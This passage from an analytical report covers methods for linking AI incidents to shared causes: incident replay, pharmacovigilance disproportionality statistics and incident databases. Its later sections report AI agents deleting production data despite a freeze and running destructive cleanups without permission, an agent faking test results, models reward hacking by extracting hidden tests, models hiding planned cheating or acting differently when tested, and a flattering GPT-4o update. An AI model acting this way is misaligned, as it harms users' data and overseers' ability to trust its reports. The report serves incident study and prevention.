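Comparing more functions would not necessarily help. Suppose a function damages some text and passes it on, and the program crashes two steps later. If the shortcut compares too many functions, it will separate crashes that reached the faulty function by different routes. If it compares only the last two, it may merge these crashes with those from a different fault that damages the same text. Analysts have a similar problem when they choose how much detail to include in a cause sentence for an AI incident.

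Even with three functions, the shortcut grouped crashes from different bugs and separated crashes from the same bug. About 16% of the function lists appeared with more than one bug. One bug had produced only two crashes, and both had function lists shared with other bugs, so a developer using this shortcut could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

Later methods come much closer to the patch standard. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) first shortened each crashing run to its essential steps and then compared the runs' paths through the code. It sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs into 48 groups, while other methods produced at least ten times too many. But a method can produce roughly the right number of groups and still put the wrong crashes in them. When *GPTrace* (2025) tested Igor on other programs, Igor often mixed different bugs in one group and split single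 bugs across several.

GPTrace compares crashes using embeddings from a language model, and it was generally more accurate than the older methods in that test. Embeddings separate causes poorly in news stories. They probably work better on crashes because technical crash data describes what the program was doing when it failed, while a news story mostly describes the consequences.

Crash reports from ordinary users are also hard to group. In a manual check of 100 reports about Eclipse, a programming tool, the model in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) ranked the correct group first for 75, compared with 59 for an older method. A developer could use such a ranking to find likely matches but would still need a patch to confirm them.

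A crash can also disappear when the bug hasn't been fixed. For example, a program that reads the wrong part of its memory may crash only if that part is off limits, so an unrelated change to the memory layout could stop the crash. Klees and colleagues therefore used tools that detect such errors even when the program keeps running. They also didn't count a change as a fix unless they could explain why it stopped the crash.

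### Replaying an AI incident

A developer can replay an incident to test a suspected cause, even though nobody can patch a language model as precisely as an ordinary program. For the deleted database in report A, the developer would restore the agent's instructions, the company's notice of the freeze, the tools and the files in an isolated copy of the system. The developer would then run the agent on the same task many times, first under the original conditions and then with one suspected factor changed.

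The factor could be the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a tool permission or part of the training data. The system prompt is the easiest to test because the developer only has to edit text. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa during unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. A developer could check this by replaying the conversations with and without the change. Changing the training data is much harder because it requires training another version of the model.

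Many replays are necessary because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. Suppose the agent in report A deletes the database in 40 of 200 replays, and in 16 of 200 after a change to its training. The failure rate has fallen from 20% to 8%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 5 to 19 percentage points. With only 25 replays of each version, the same rates would give an interval of about −7 to 31 points, so the change could have raised the failure rate.

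Rare failures take far more replays to reproduce. If an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Many serious incidents may be this rare, since a popular agent can carry out millions of tasks.

To test whether A and C (the emptied email archive) share a cause, the developer has to replay both. If the same training change cuts the failure rate from 20% to 8% in A and from 15% to 5% in C, they share a cause with respect to that change. The developer should also replay D, where planted instructions triggered the deletion. If D's rate falls just as much, the change may have made the model more reluctant to delete anything, rather than better at keeping to limits.

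It also helps to include a dummy change, such as rewording an unrelated sentence in the prompt. Small edits can alter a model's behaviour by themselves, so the real change should have a clearly larger effect than the dummy.

When an agent's permissions are restricted, its failure rate can't show whether the model has changed. An agent without permission to delete databases will delete none, so its failure rate falls to zero even if the model still tries to delete them. The drop shows that the safeguard works, but counting attempted deletions instead would show whether the model behaves differently.

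A replay's accuracy depends on the records of the original incident. If nobody saved the web page in D, the developer has to reconstruct it, and the agent may respond differently to the reconstruction. The developer may also have retired the model. It could test a later version, as investigators tested other valves when they couldn't test the one from flight 585, but the later version may lack the fault. And if a model detects that a replay is staged, it may behave more carefully than it did in the original incident.

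### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users complained that the model praised bad ideas and endorsed harmful decisions. The complaints involved different conversations and possible harms, but the update could have caused all the behavior they described.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and within days it began restoring the previous version of the model. Restoring it was close to a replay with one factor changed, but that factor was a whole update. If the flattery fell when the old version returned, something in the update caused it. Because the rollback removed all of the update's changes at once, it was impossible to tell from the rollback alone which change was responsible.

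According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that the problem came from changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In its own account, OpenAI highlighted a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI also suspected a combination of changes, which is hard to find by testing one change at a time. Here are invented rates of flattery for every combination of the three changes.

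| Changes included | Replies that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Feedback | 7% |
| Memory | 5% |
| Fresher data | 5% |
| Feedback and memory | 13% |
| Feedback and fresher data | 12% |
| Memory and fresher data | 6% |
| All three | 30% |

If a developer added each change separately to the old model, the rate would rise by 3, 1 and 1 percentage points. Summing these increases would suggest a rate of 9% for the full update, but the real rate is 30%. If the developer instead removed each change separately from the full update, the rate would fall by 24, 18 and 17 points. Each change would then appear to cause most of the problem, because the high rate depends on all three.

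Both developers would have measured correctly. Each change is a cause relative to the full update, since removing any one of them would have helped. To see how the changes interact, a developer has to test them in combination. Testing every combination takes only eight versions for three changes but 1,024 for ten, so in practice a developer would have to choose which combinations to try.

Outsiders can use dates to rule out some suspected links without access to the model. The update can't explain a conversation from before 25 April, or one from after OpenAI had fully restored the old version unless the harm had begun by then.

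### Different misbehaviours with a shared internal feature

Replays show whether a change affects two incidents, but not what happens inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity, have found evidence that very different kinds of misbehaviour can share a mechanism.

Their work began with a surprising result from early 2025. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Someone who read only the outputs would have had little reason to connect a security flaw with, say, a remark that humans are inferior to machines.

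Later that year, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which found the same effect after training on other kinds of bad material. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder to divide that activity into features. Several of the features that changed seemed to represent misaligned characters, or personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over the behaviour. Strengthening it made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

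This is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and watched the behaviour change. They could also use the feature to predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to largely restore a misaligned model.

But these researchers deliberately trained models on bad material and were not explaining real incidents. The deleted database and the emptied archive may not involve a toxic persona, since an agent might exceed a limit because it gives too much weight to finishing its task. A developer could check by recording the feature during replays of A and C, and then suppressing it in both. If only A's failure rate fell, the two would not share that cause. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because the test requires access to the model's internal activity.

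A feature can also be too general to be useful. If suppressing it makes a model less likely to cause harm of any kind, the feature will link almost every incident, as the cause code "poor oversight" does.

### Repairs that hide the fault

A change can reduce failures without removing their cause, just as a change in memory layout can stop a crash without fixing the bug. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a coding test by skipping some of the checks. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the misbehaviour. A developer who counted only stated plans to cheat might then see a large improvement while the cheating continued.

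One defence is to test the repair on incidents that the developer did not use to design it. If a repair designed using only replays of A also reduces failures in C, it probably does more than block one way of deleting a database.

Outsiders without access to the systems can at least record what people did after each incident. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorted incidents by these responses, using 9,705 media articles from three collections. A language model found explicit responses in 6,893 of the articles. The researchers started with MIT's list of ways to reduce AI risks, which came from published frameworks, and expanded it to 32 labels. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for responses missing from the original list.

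The new categories cover restrictions on systems, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. An analyst could use the restrictions category to find incidents with a common remedy, such as two companies each withdrawing an agent's right to delete files. The other categories are less useful for this purpose because two companies may both deny responsibility or face lawsuits after unrelated failures.

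The labels also describe what people did, whether or not it worked. If both companies withdrew their agents' permission to delete files, an analyst would still need to know whether the agents later caused similar harm in other ways, such as by overwriting files, and news coverage often ends before anyone finds out.

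## Finding a recurring cause in report counts

Replays and repairs can test a suspected link, but in a database of thousands of incidents, somebody first has to notice that a cause turns up unusually often. Drug regulators receive far more reports than anyone could read, so they count how often people report each side effect for each drug and treat an unusually high count as a signal. The same calculation works for AI incidents, with models in place of drugs and cause codes in place of side effects. Whether it finds anything depends a great deal on how the codes group the incidents.

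### Comparing shares instead of rates

Regulators seldom know how many people a drug harmed or how many took it, so they usually can't calculate its risk by dividing the first number by the second. Doctors and patients report only some reactions, and a reporting system has no records of people who took no drug. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the usual substitute, which uses reports about other drugs as the comparison group.

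If headaches make up 6% of the reports for one drug and 2% of the reports for all others, they deserve a closer look, however many people took the drug. Suppose the drug has U users, a share r of them get headaches, and people report a share q of those headaches. The database then contains U × r × q headache reports. The count for every other reaction to the drug also contains U, so U cancels when we divide the headache reports by all the drug's reports. But q doesn't cancel, so a high share can mean that the reaction is common or that people are especially likely to report it.

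Analysts use several measures based on this idea. Let a be the number of reports with both the drug and the effect, b the number with the drug but not the effect, c the number with the effect but not the drug, and d the number with neither.

- The **proportional reporting ratio (PRR)** is the effect's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of all other reports: [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].
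- The **reporting odds ratio** compares odds instead of shares: (a / b) / (c / d).
- The **information component** is log₂(O / E), where O is the observed count, a, and E is the count expected if the drug and the effect were unrelated. E is the drug's total multiplied by the effect's total, divided by the number of reports in the database.

Analysts add 0.5 to both O and E before calculating the information component. If a database has one report of a pair and the expected count is 0.01, the plain ratio is 100. With 0.5 added to each, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9, so a single coincidence doesn't go to the top of the list.

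### A worked case

Suppose a database has 2,000 incidents, and 200 of them involve one model family, meaning a set of related models from one developer. The code "stated limit overridden" applies to 60 incidents, including 12 from the family.

| | Stated limit overridden | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model family | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other systems | 48 | 1,752 | 1,800 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

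The code covers 6% of the family's incidents and 2.67% of the others, so the PRR is 2.25. The reporting odds ratio is 2.33. Since the family accounts for a tenth of all incidents, we would expect it to account for six of the 60 with the code. It has 12, so the information component is log₂(12/6), or 1. Adding the halves lowers it to 0.94. (Tan and colleagues define the PRR with the drug and the effect exchanged, which would give 2.06 here.)

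A difference this large could also arise by chance. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the four counts in the table are from their expected values. To calculate it, the analyst squares each difference, divides it by the expected value, and adds up the four results. Here chi-squared is 6.9, or 5.8 with Yates's correction, which reduces each difference by 0.5 before squaring to allow for small counts.

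This pair passes the usual screen, which requires a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three cases, but it doesn't pass comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR runs from 1.2 to 4.2. Analysts who use the information component often require the lower end of its interval to be above zero, and here it is almost exactly zero. The result justifies reading the 12 incidents, but not announcing that the family has a problem.

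### Split causes and repeated events

Suppose the database has no cause codes and records only what happened. The 60 incidents fall under three labels, "database deleted", "mailbox emptied" and "unwanted payment". Each label has 20 incidents, four of them from the family. The table compares counting by label with three other ways of counting.

| How the analyst counts | The family | All other systems | PRR | Chi-squared | Passes the screen? |
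|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause code | 12 of 200 | 48 of 1,800 | 2.25 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Each of three surface labels | 4 of 200 | 16 of 1,800 | 2.25 | 2.2 | No |
| Each surface label, plus 20 incidents with other causes | 6 of 200 | 34 of 1,800 | 1.59 | 1.1 | No |
| One cause code, after merging duplicates | 4 of 192 | 48 of 1,800 | 0.78 | 0.2 | No |

Splitting the cause across separate labels leaves the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) at 2.25, but each label then has too few incidents to rule out chance, so the signal disappears. The database would have to grow by almost 80%, with the same proportions, for each label to pass the test for chance. At the AI Incident Database's average of about 30 new incident numbers a month since late 2022, that would take more than four years.

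Real surface labels would do worse, because they also include incidents with other causes. The label "Database deleted" would cover both report A, where the agent ignored a freeze, and report D, where it obeyed planted instructions. In the third row, each label gains 20 such incidents, a tenth of them from the family. This dilutes the excess, so the PRR also falls below 2.

The last row shows the opposite error, in which duplicate records alone create the signal. Suppose the family's 12 incidents with the code are four events, each recorded three times. Once an editor merges the duplicates, the family has a smaller share of such incidents than other systems do.

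Even evenly spread duplicates can make labels pass the screen. If the database recorded every incident three times, each PRR would stay the same but each chi-squared would triple. The surface labels in the second row would then pass with a chi-squared of 6.7, without any new evidence.

### Groupings of medical terms

Medicine has the same problem with split categories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) codes drug reactions with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), whose terms are so specific that two doctors can easily choose different ones for the same condition. MedDRA also groups its terms at several levels, but the broadest groups mostly follow parts of the body, so a condition that affects several parts is scattered across several groups.

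To deal with this, specialists maintain Standardised MedDRA Queries, lists of terms from anywhere in the dictionary that may indicate one condition. Many have a narrow version, with terms that almost certainly fit, and a broad version that finds more cases but also produces more false alarms.

Some queries also match combinations of symptoms. The query for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, accepts any report with a specific term such as "anaphylactic shock". It also accepts reports that combine certain symptoms, such as a breathing problem with a skin reaction like hives. Either symptom alone is weak evidence, but together they suggest anaphylaxis even if the reporter didn't use the word.

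An AI database could define a query for "stated limit overridden" in much the same way. The narrow version would return incidents with that code. The broad version would also return any incident where a system took a destructive action after a person had restricted what it could do. The broad version would find A and C even if no reporter had named the cause. It would also find some incidents in which the agent had never received the restriction, so someone would have to read the results.

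Maintainers should write such queries before looking at the counts, because an analyst who chooses the grouping afterwards can nearly always find one that passes the screen. A program called TreeScan offers a more systematic way to search, looking for an excess at several levels of a hierarchy of terms at once. *MDDC* (Liu, Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2024) instead uses the correlations between side effects. Part of its method flags a count when it is higher than the counts for related effects would predict. This can help to find a single unusual count, but if three surface labels rise together, each might make the others look normal.

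### Clustering reports about HPV vaccines

Vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, came into use in 2006. In 2013, three countries raised different concerns about them: complex regional pain syndrome in Japan, long-lasting fatigue in the Netherlands, and, in Denmark, postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. These conditions are hard to diagnose and their symptoms overlap, so doctors might have been reporting similar cases under different names.

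Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, looked for such cases in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. They used 39,953 reports with at least two reaction terms each. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each report comes from one of several hidden groups and that each group has its own probability for every term. It assigns reports to groups at random, estimates the probabilities, reassigns the reports to fit, and repeats. Because the result depends on the random start, the researchers ran the analysis 100 times. A report stayed in a cluster if it shared a group with another member of the cluster in at least 90 runs.

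Only 54 clusters had five or more reports. The four largest contained 71% of all the reports and described known reactions, such as sore arms, rashes and fainting. Four smaller clusters, with 694 reports between them, instead described headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting. Between 44% and 89% of the reports in these clusters were classed as serious, compared with 24% of HPV vaccine reports overall.

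Only 15% of the 694 reports named POTS, complex regional pain syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome. After reading the cases, the researchers judged 77.5% relevant to the safety concerns. A search by diagnosis would therefore have missed most of the relevant reports. Similarly, a search for deleted databases would miss the emptied mailbox.

Chandler and colleagues then calculated a PRR for the combination of symptoms in females aged 9 to 25. The combination appeared in 596 of 45,780 HPV vaccine reports (1.3%) and 175 of 32,839 reports for other vaccines (0.53%), which gives a PRR of 2.44. Excluding reports from Japan and Denmark, where two of the concerns had started, lowered the PRR only to 2.28.

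This still didn't establish that the vaccine was the cause, and Chandler and colleagues said so. Many reports lacked the details needed for a medical judgement. The researchers also chose the combination because it stood out in HPV vaccine reports, then tested it on largely the same reports, which made a high ratio more likely. A fairer test would have used reports that arrived later.

The European Medicines Agency, however, reviewed the concerns in 2015 and concluded that the evidence did not suggest that the vaccines caused POTS or complex regional pain syndrome. The largest safety studies had not found a problem either. Chandler and colleagues objected that such studies counted only defined diagnoses, and so could miss patients without one. That objection is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the vaccine harmed those patients.

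A later Danish study, *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports after human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination* (2019), applied the same kind of method to 963 serious reports. Headache, dizziness and fatigue were prominent in all four of its clusters, but these complaints are common among girls and young women, vaccinated or not. One cluster probably came from extra reporting after clinics and the media drew attention to chronic fatigue and POTS. The Danish regulator also treated every POTS report as serious, which by itself would make POTS more common among serious reports.

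Clustering can group cases that doctors filed under different names, but it can also group cases that people reported because of the same television programme. An analyst who finds a cluster of AI incidents in which agents exceeded limits needs to check when the reports arrived and who submitted them before looking for a fault in the model.

### Publicity, masking and the comparison group

Here are four ways in which the PRR of 2.25 from the worked case could mislead an analyst, again with invented numbers.

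| Situation | The family | All other systems | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 12 of 200 | 48 of 1,800 | 2.25 |
| Without six reports prompted by a news story | 6 of 194 | 48 of 1,800 | 1.16 |
| After a scandal adds 60 such incidents from another family | 12 of 200 | 108 of 1,860 | 1.03 |
| Compared only with other AI agents | 12 of 200 | 48 of 600 | 0.75 |
| After the developer halves the family's other failures | 12 of 106 | 48 of 1,800 | 4.25 |

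Publicity distorts report counts most when it concerns one product and one failure. If a story led people to report all of the family's failures more often, the extra reports would largely cancel out. But a story about an agent that ignored a freeze makes people more likely to report that agent ignoring other limits, and six extra reports would be enough to produce the signal.

To limit the effect of publicity, Chandler and colleagues used only reports received before 2015, because a Danish television programme about the vaccine and a widely publicised European review both came out in 2015. They also checked when the 694 cases had arrived. The count rose from four in 2009 to 209 in 2010, when a backlog of American reports entered the database. An AI database could show a similar jump after an editor spent a month researching one company.

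Masking hides a real signal. In the third row, another model family has a widely publicised series of the same failure, so the failure becomes common in the comparison group and the first family no longer stands out. An analyst can check for masking by removing the most heavily reported product and recalculating the ratio.

The choice of comparison group can also create a signal. Most of the other 1,800 incidents might involve image generators, chatbots and cars, which rarely receive a limit like "suggest deletions but don't make them". If the family consists of agents, it will seem to have unusually many failures to follow such limits simply because agents receive them more often. Compared with only the 600 other incidents that involve agents, it has fewer of these failures than expected. Chandler and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem by comparing HPV vaccines only with other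 vaccines, and only in females of the same ages.

For the last row, suppose the developer fixes half of the family's other failures while this one continues as before. The family is safer, but the PRR almost doubles because this failure makes up a larger share of a smaller total. A high PRR means that a failure is prominent among a system's reports, not that the system fails more often than other systems.

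### Counting uses as well as harms

To learn whether a failure is becoming more likely, an analyst needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations or tasks in which it could have happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI systems, and how often each use leads to harm.

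The framework estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. When exposure is rising, the problem is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if harm per use is falling. When exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if harm per use is also falling. If the data can't support an answer, the result is "unclassifiable".

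One test of the method covered American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot, and counted the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The incident databases suggested a steep increase. From 2024 to 2025, the matching entries found by a language model rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor. But many of the OECD entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots, and removing these left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

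To get the denominator, Mengesha and colleagues combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They also used OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
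| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations containing one fell by almost half. Each conversation had probably become safer, but someone who looked only at incident counts would conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

The figures are uncertain. OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a probability of about 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

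Someone must define the harm before using the framework, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it will not identify new mechanisms of harm. Analysts can use disproportionality measures such as the PRR to search for unexpected combinations, but these measures can't be used to measure risk. They could use a PRR to decide which failure to investigate, then look for a denominator for that failure alone.

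### Testing thousands of pairs

A database with 50 model families and 40 cause codes has 2,000 pairs to test. Even if no family were linked to any cause, about 2.3% of pairs, or roughly 45, would show an excess with chi-squared above 4 by chance. The other two conditions of the screen would remove some of these, but an analyst should still expect false signals. Repeating the search every month adds more chances for one to appear.

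Tan and colleagues explain that the PRR and the reporting odds ratio treat each pair separately, which can inflate the share of signals that are false. One remedy, used by Liu and colleagues, is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst ranks the pairs from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no link. With 2,000 pairs and a target of 5% false signals, the limit is 0.05/2,000 for the first pair, twice that for the second, and so on. The procedure accepts every pair down to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

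The p-value in the worked case is about 0.009. It would have to rank around 350th or later to meet its limit, so it would almost certainly fail. The same p-value would be much more persuasive if someone had suspected that family and cause beforehand and run only one test.

Another approach is to accept a signal only when several measures detect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse events following HPV vaccine reported to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, required all four of their measures to do so. This removes vaccine-event pairs that look unusual only because of how one formula handles small numbers. But all four measures use the same counts, so duplicate reports or a news story that prompts extra reports will distort all of them.

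### The FDA's new system and AI medical devices

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases, which together had received about 6 million reports a year. It covers drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add all its other products by the end of May. Medical device reports seem to have taken longer, since the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still said in July that they "will become available" in the new system during 2026.

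The main change is that the FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. The FDA says the system will also hold consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions, and will allow surveillance across product types. An analyst could then look for a fault that affects both a drug and the device that delivers it.

The new system doesn't solve the problems of counting. It still has no figures for how many people used a product, and faster publication could encourage a wave of similar reports. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* notes that the requirements for reporting vaccine reactions have not changed. Device data also contains duplicates because several parties can report the same event. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all do so, the FDA's files contain four records of it.

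The device reports matter here because they already include AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, or 63% between them. (Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product types account for only 82%.)

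These two products may not be unusually bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and there is no way to tell without data on use. The two products also account for so many reports that masking is likely, because anyone who compares a new AI device with "all other AI devices" is comparing it mostly with reports of misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings.

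The reports contain little about causes. About 91% have the event type "malfunction", none includes the location, and about a third lack the date. The only two deaths in the data were apparently unrelated to the device. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's categories don't suit typical AI faults, such as a model becoming less accurate as the patient population changes. A device with this kind of fault may be working exactly as its maker built it, so a doctor may see no malfunction to report.

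More detailed codes exist, but they don't separate AI faults well either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) used an international scheme with 27 main categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI. In FDA data for April to August 2026, the code "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times and the code for "no appropriate term available" 15,295 times. The FDA lists no field in its device files that records whether the device uses AI, so researchers have to match reports to lists of AI products.

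Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee complete reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found the FDA had allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

### Using these methods on news-based databases

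The same arithmetic works for AI incidents, but it needs one record per event, a field that reliably identifies the system, and a cause code that distinguishes "absent" from "unknown". Most public records lack at least one of these. If coders examine one famous model's incidents closely and leave the cause blank for other models, the famous model will have a high PRR for every cause they code. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only incidents whose cause somebody has looked for, though few may remain.

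The numbers are also small. Suppose a model family accounts for 5% of the 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026, and a cause code for 2%. We would expect between one and two incidents to have both by chance. Three would give a PRR of 2.4 and a chi-squared of 2.2, which fails the screen, while four would give 3.3 and 5.6, which passes. One duplicate or one wrong code could therefore change whether the screen flags a signal.

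Publicity is a bigger problem than in drug safety because AI incident databases depend heavily on the press. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harms. A reporter who has just covered one company's agent deleting files is also more likely to pursue a similar story about the same company. This raises the count for only that pair, so dividing by the family's total doesn't remove the bias.

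A simple check is to leave out one source at a time. In their registry of agent failures, Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of the records in which a generative system acted involved real harm. The share rose to 31% without the largest source and to 40% without the ten largest. If a signal depends on one website or journalist, the analyst should ask how that source chooses its stories.

Kumar and colleagues also show how a pattern can look like a cause. The share of records with real harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may make agents dangerous, but the difference may also reflect where the records came from, because most of those on less autonomous systems came from researchers demonstrating weaknesses without harming anyone. Comparing systems only within the same kind of disclosure would be fairer, but some groups would then have just one or two records.

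For now, the order of work is probably the most useful thing to borrow from drug safety. An analyst would merge duplicates, choose the groupings in advance, compare like with like, and use the ratio only to choose which incidents to read. If a grouping came from the data itself, as it did in the HPV study, the analyst would test it on later incidents. Because these databases are so small, collecting enough new cases could take a year or more.

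## What would reveal recurring alignment failures early

Report counts can flag a recurring cause only after it has produced enough coded incidents. An alignment failure, in which an AI system acts against what its developers or users intended for reasons other than inability, may do a lot of damage before then. In 2025 and 2026, people connected several suspected failures of this kind much sooner. Journalists and editors were quick but had little evidence beyond the stories. The people who got closer to a cause had logs or test results.

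### Agents that destroyed data

On 18 July 2025, an agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, much like the agent in report A. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the Replit agent also produced fake test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The same month, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands.

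An Ars Technica article had connected the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents by 24 July. The excerpt in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* presents them as examples of the risks of letting AI write and run code unsupervised. This links them as similar stories, but their causes seem to differ. The Replit agent reportedly overrode an instruction, while Gemini CLI seems to have misunderstood what its commands would do, so only the Replit incident looks clearly like an alignment failure.

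An editor at the AI Incident Database linked the same two records. The database's text-similarity software did much worse. On the Replit page, it suggested incidents in which photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot ended up in a fountain, and a YouTube filter banned a chess channel.

More cases followed.

| Date | System | What it reportedly deleted | Explanation given |
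|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | Replit's agent | A company's production database | Agent acted despite a freeze |
| July 2025 | Google's Gemini CLI | A user's files | Agent misinterpreted a sequence of commands |
| Reported 18 March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Code | A website's production database | Setup mistake on a new laptop |
| 10 July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Most of a user's home directory | Agent got the directory's path wrong |
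| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | An engineer's production database | Test settings pointed to the live database |

The last two rows come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* and *Incident 1672*, which an editor has linked to each other. The OECD's monitor combines them in a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Counting entries would therefore give two failures in the AI Incident Database and one in the OECD's monitor.

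OpenAI offered a single explanation for the deletions on 16 July, six days after the first one. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the company had investigated a handful of reports. The deletions most often happened when the agent had full access to the computer and no sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach). The agent tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. This fits the 10 July case but doesn't explain the 13 July case, in which the agent cleaned up after a test without noticing that the test database was the live one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission settings.

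OpenAI had noticed a broader pattern before either deletion. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, two weeks before the first deletion, and reports that in internal tests Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

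The editors' links still don't connect the whole family of incidents. They link the two cases from 2025 to each other and the two GPT-5.6 cases to each other, but they don't link the two pairs. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page does list cases from both years, but it groups them by type of product, so it also includes a ransomware operator who used a coding agent to break into companies. Other records on the page involve Google's Gemini 3.5, which reportedly caused an outage and generated false recovery records, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which reportedly reset a live database.

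A company can also make a link and then withdraw it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal Amazon documents that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) traces that trend to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before Amazon's staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon says only one incident involved AI and that a user's error caused it. Without the engineering records, an outsider can't tell whether the edit corrected a mistake or hid a pattern.

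### Models that gamed their tests

The second family is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (5 June 2025) connected examples from several developers' models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had better evidence than a journalist would because it had set the tasks and could see models exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When METR asked the models about these strategies, they disavowed them, which suggests that they knew what users wanted.

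*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists cases from across the field. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which test it was taking and tried to recover the answers in 18 runs, succeeding in two. In June, the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts at coding problems by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes. Days later, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted a task's hidden tests.

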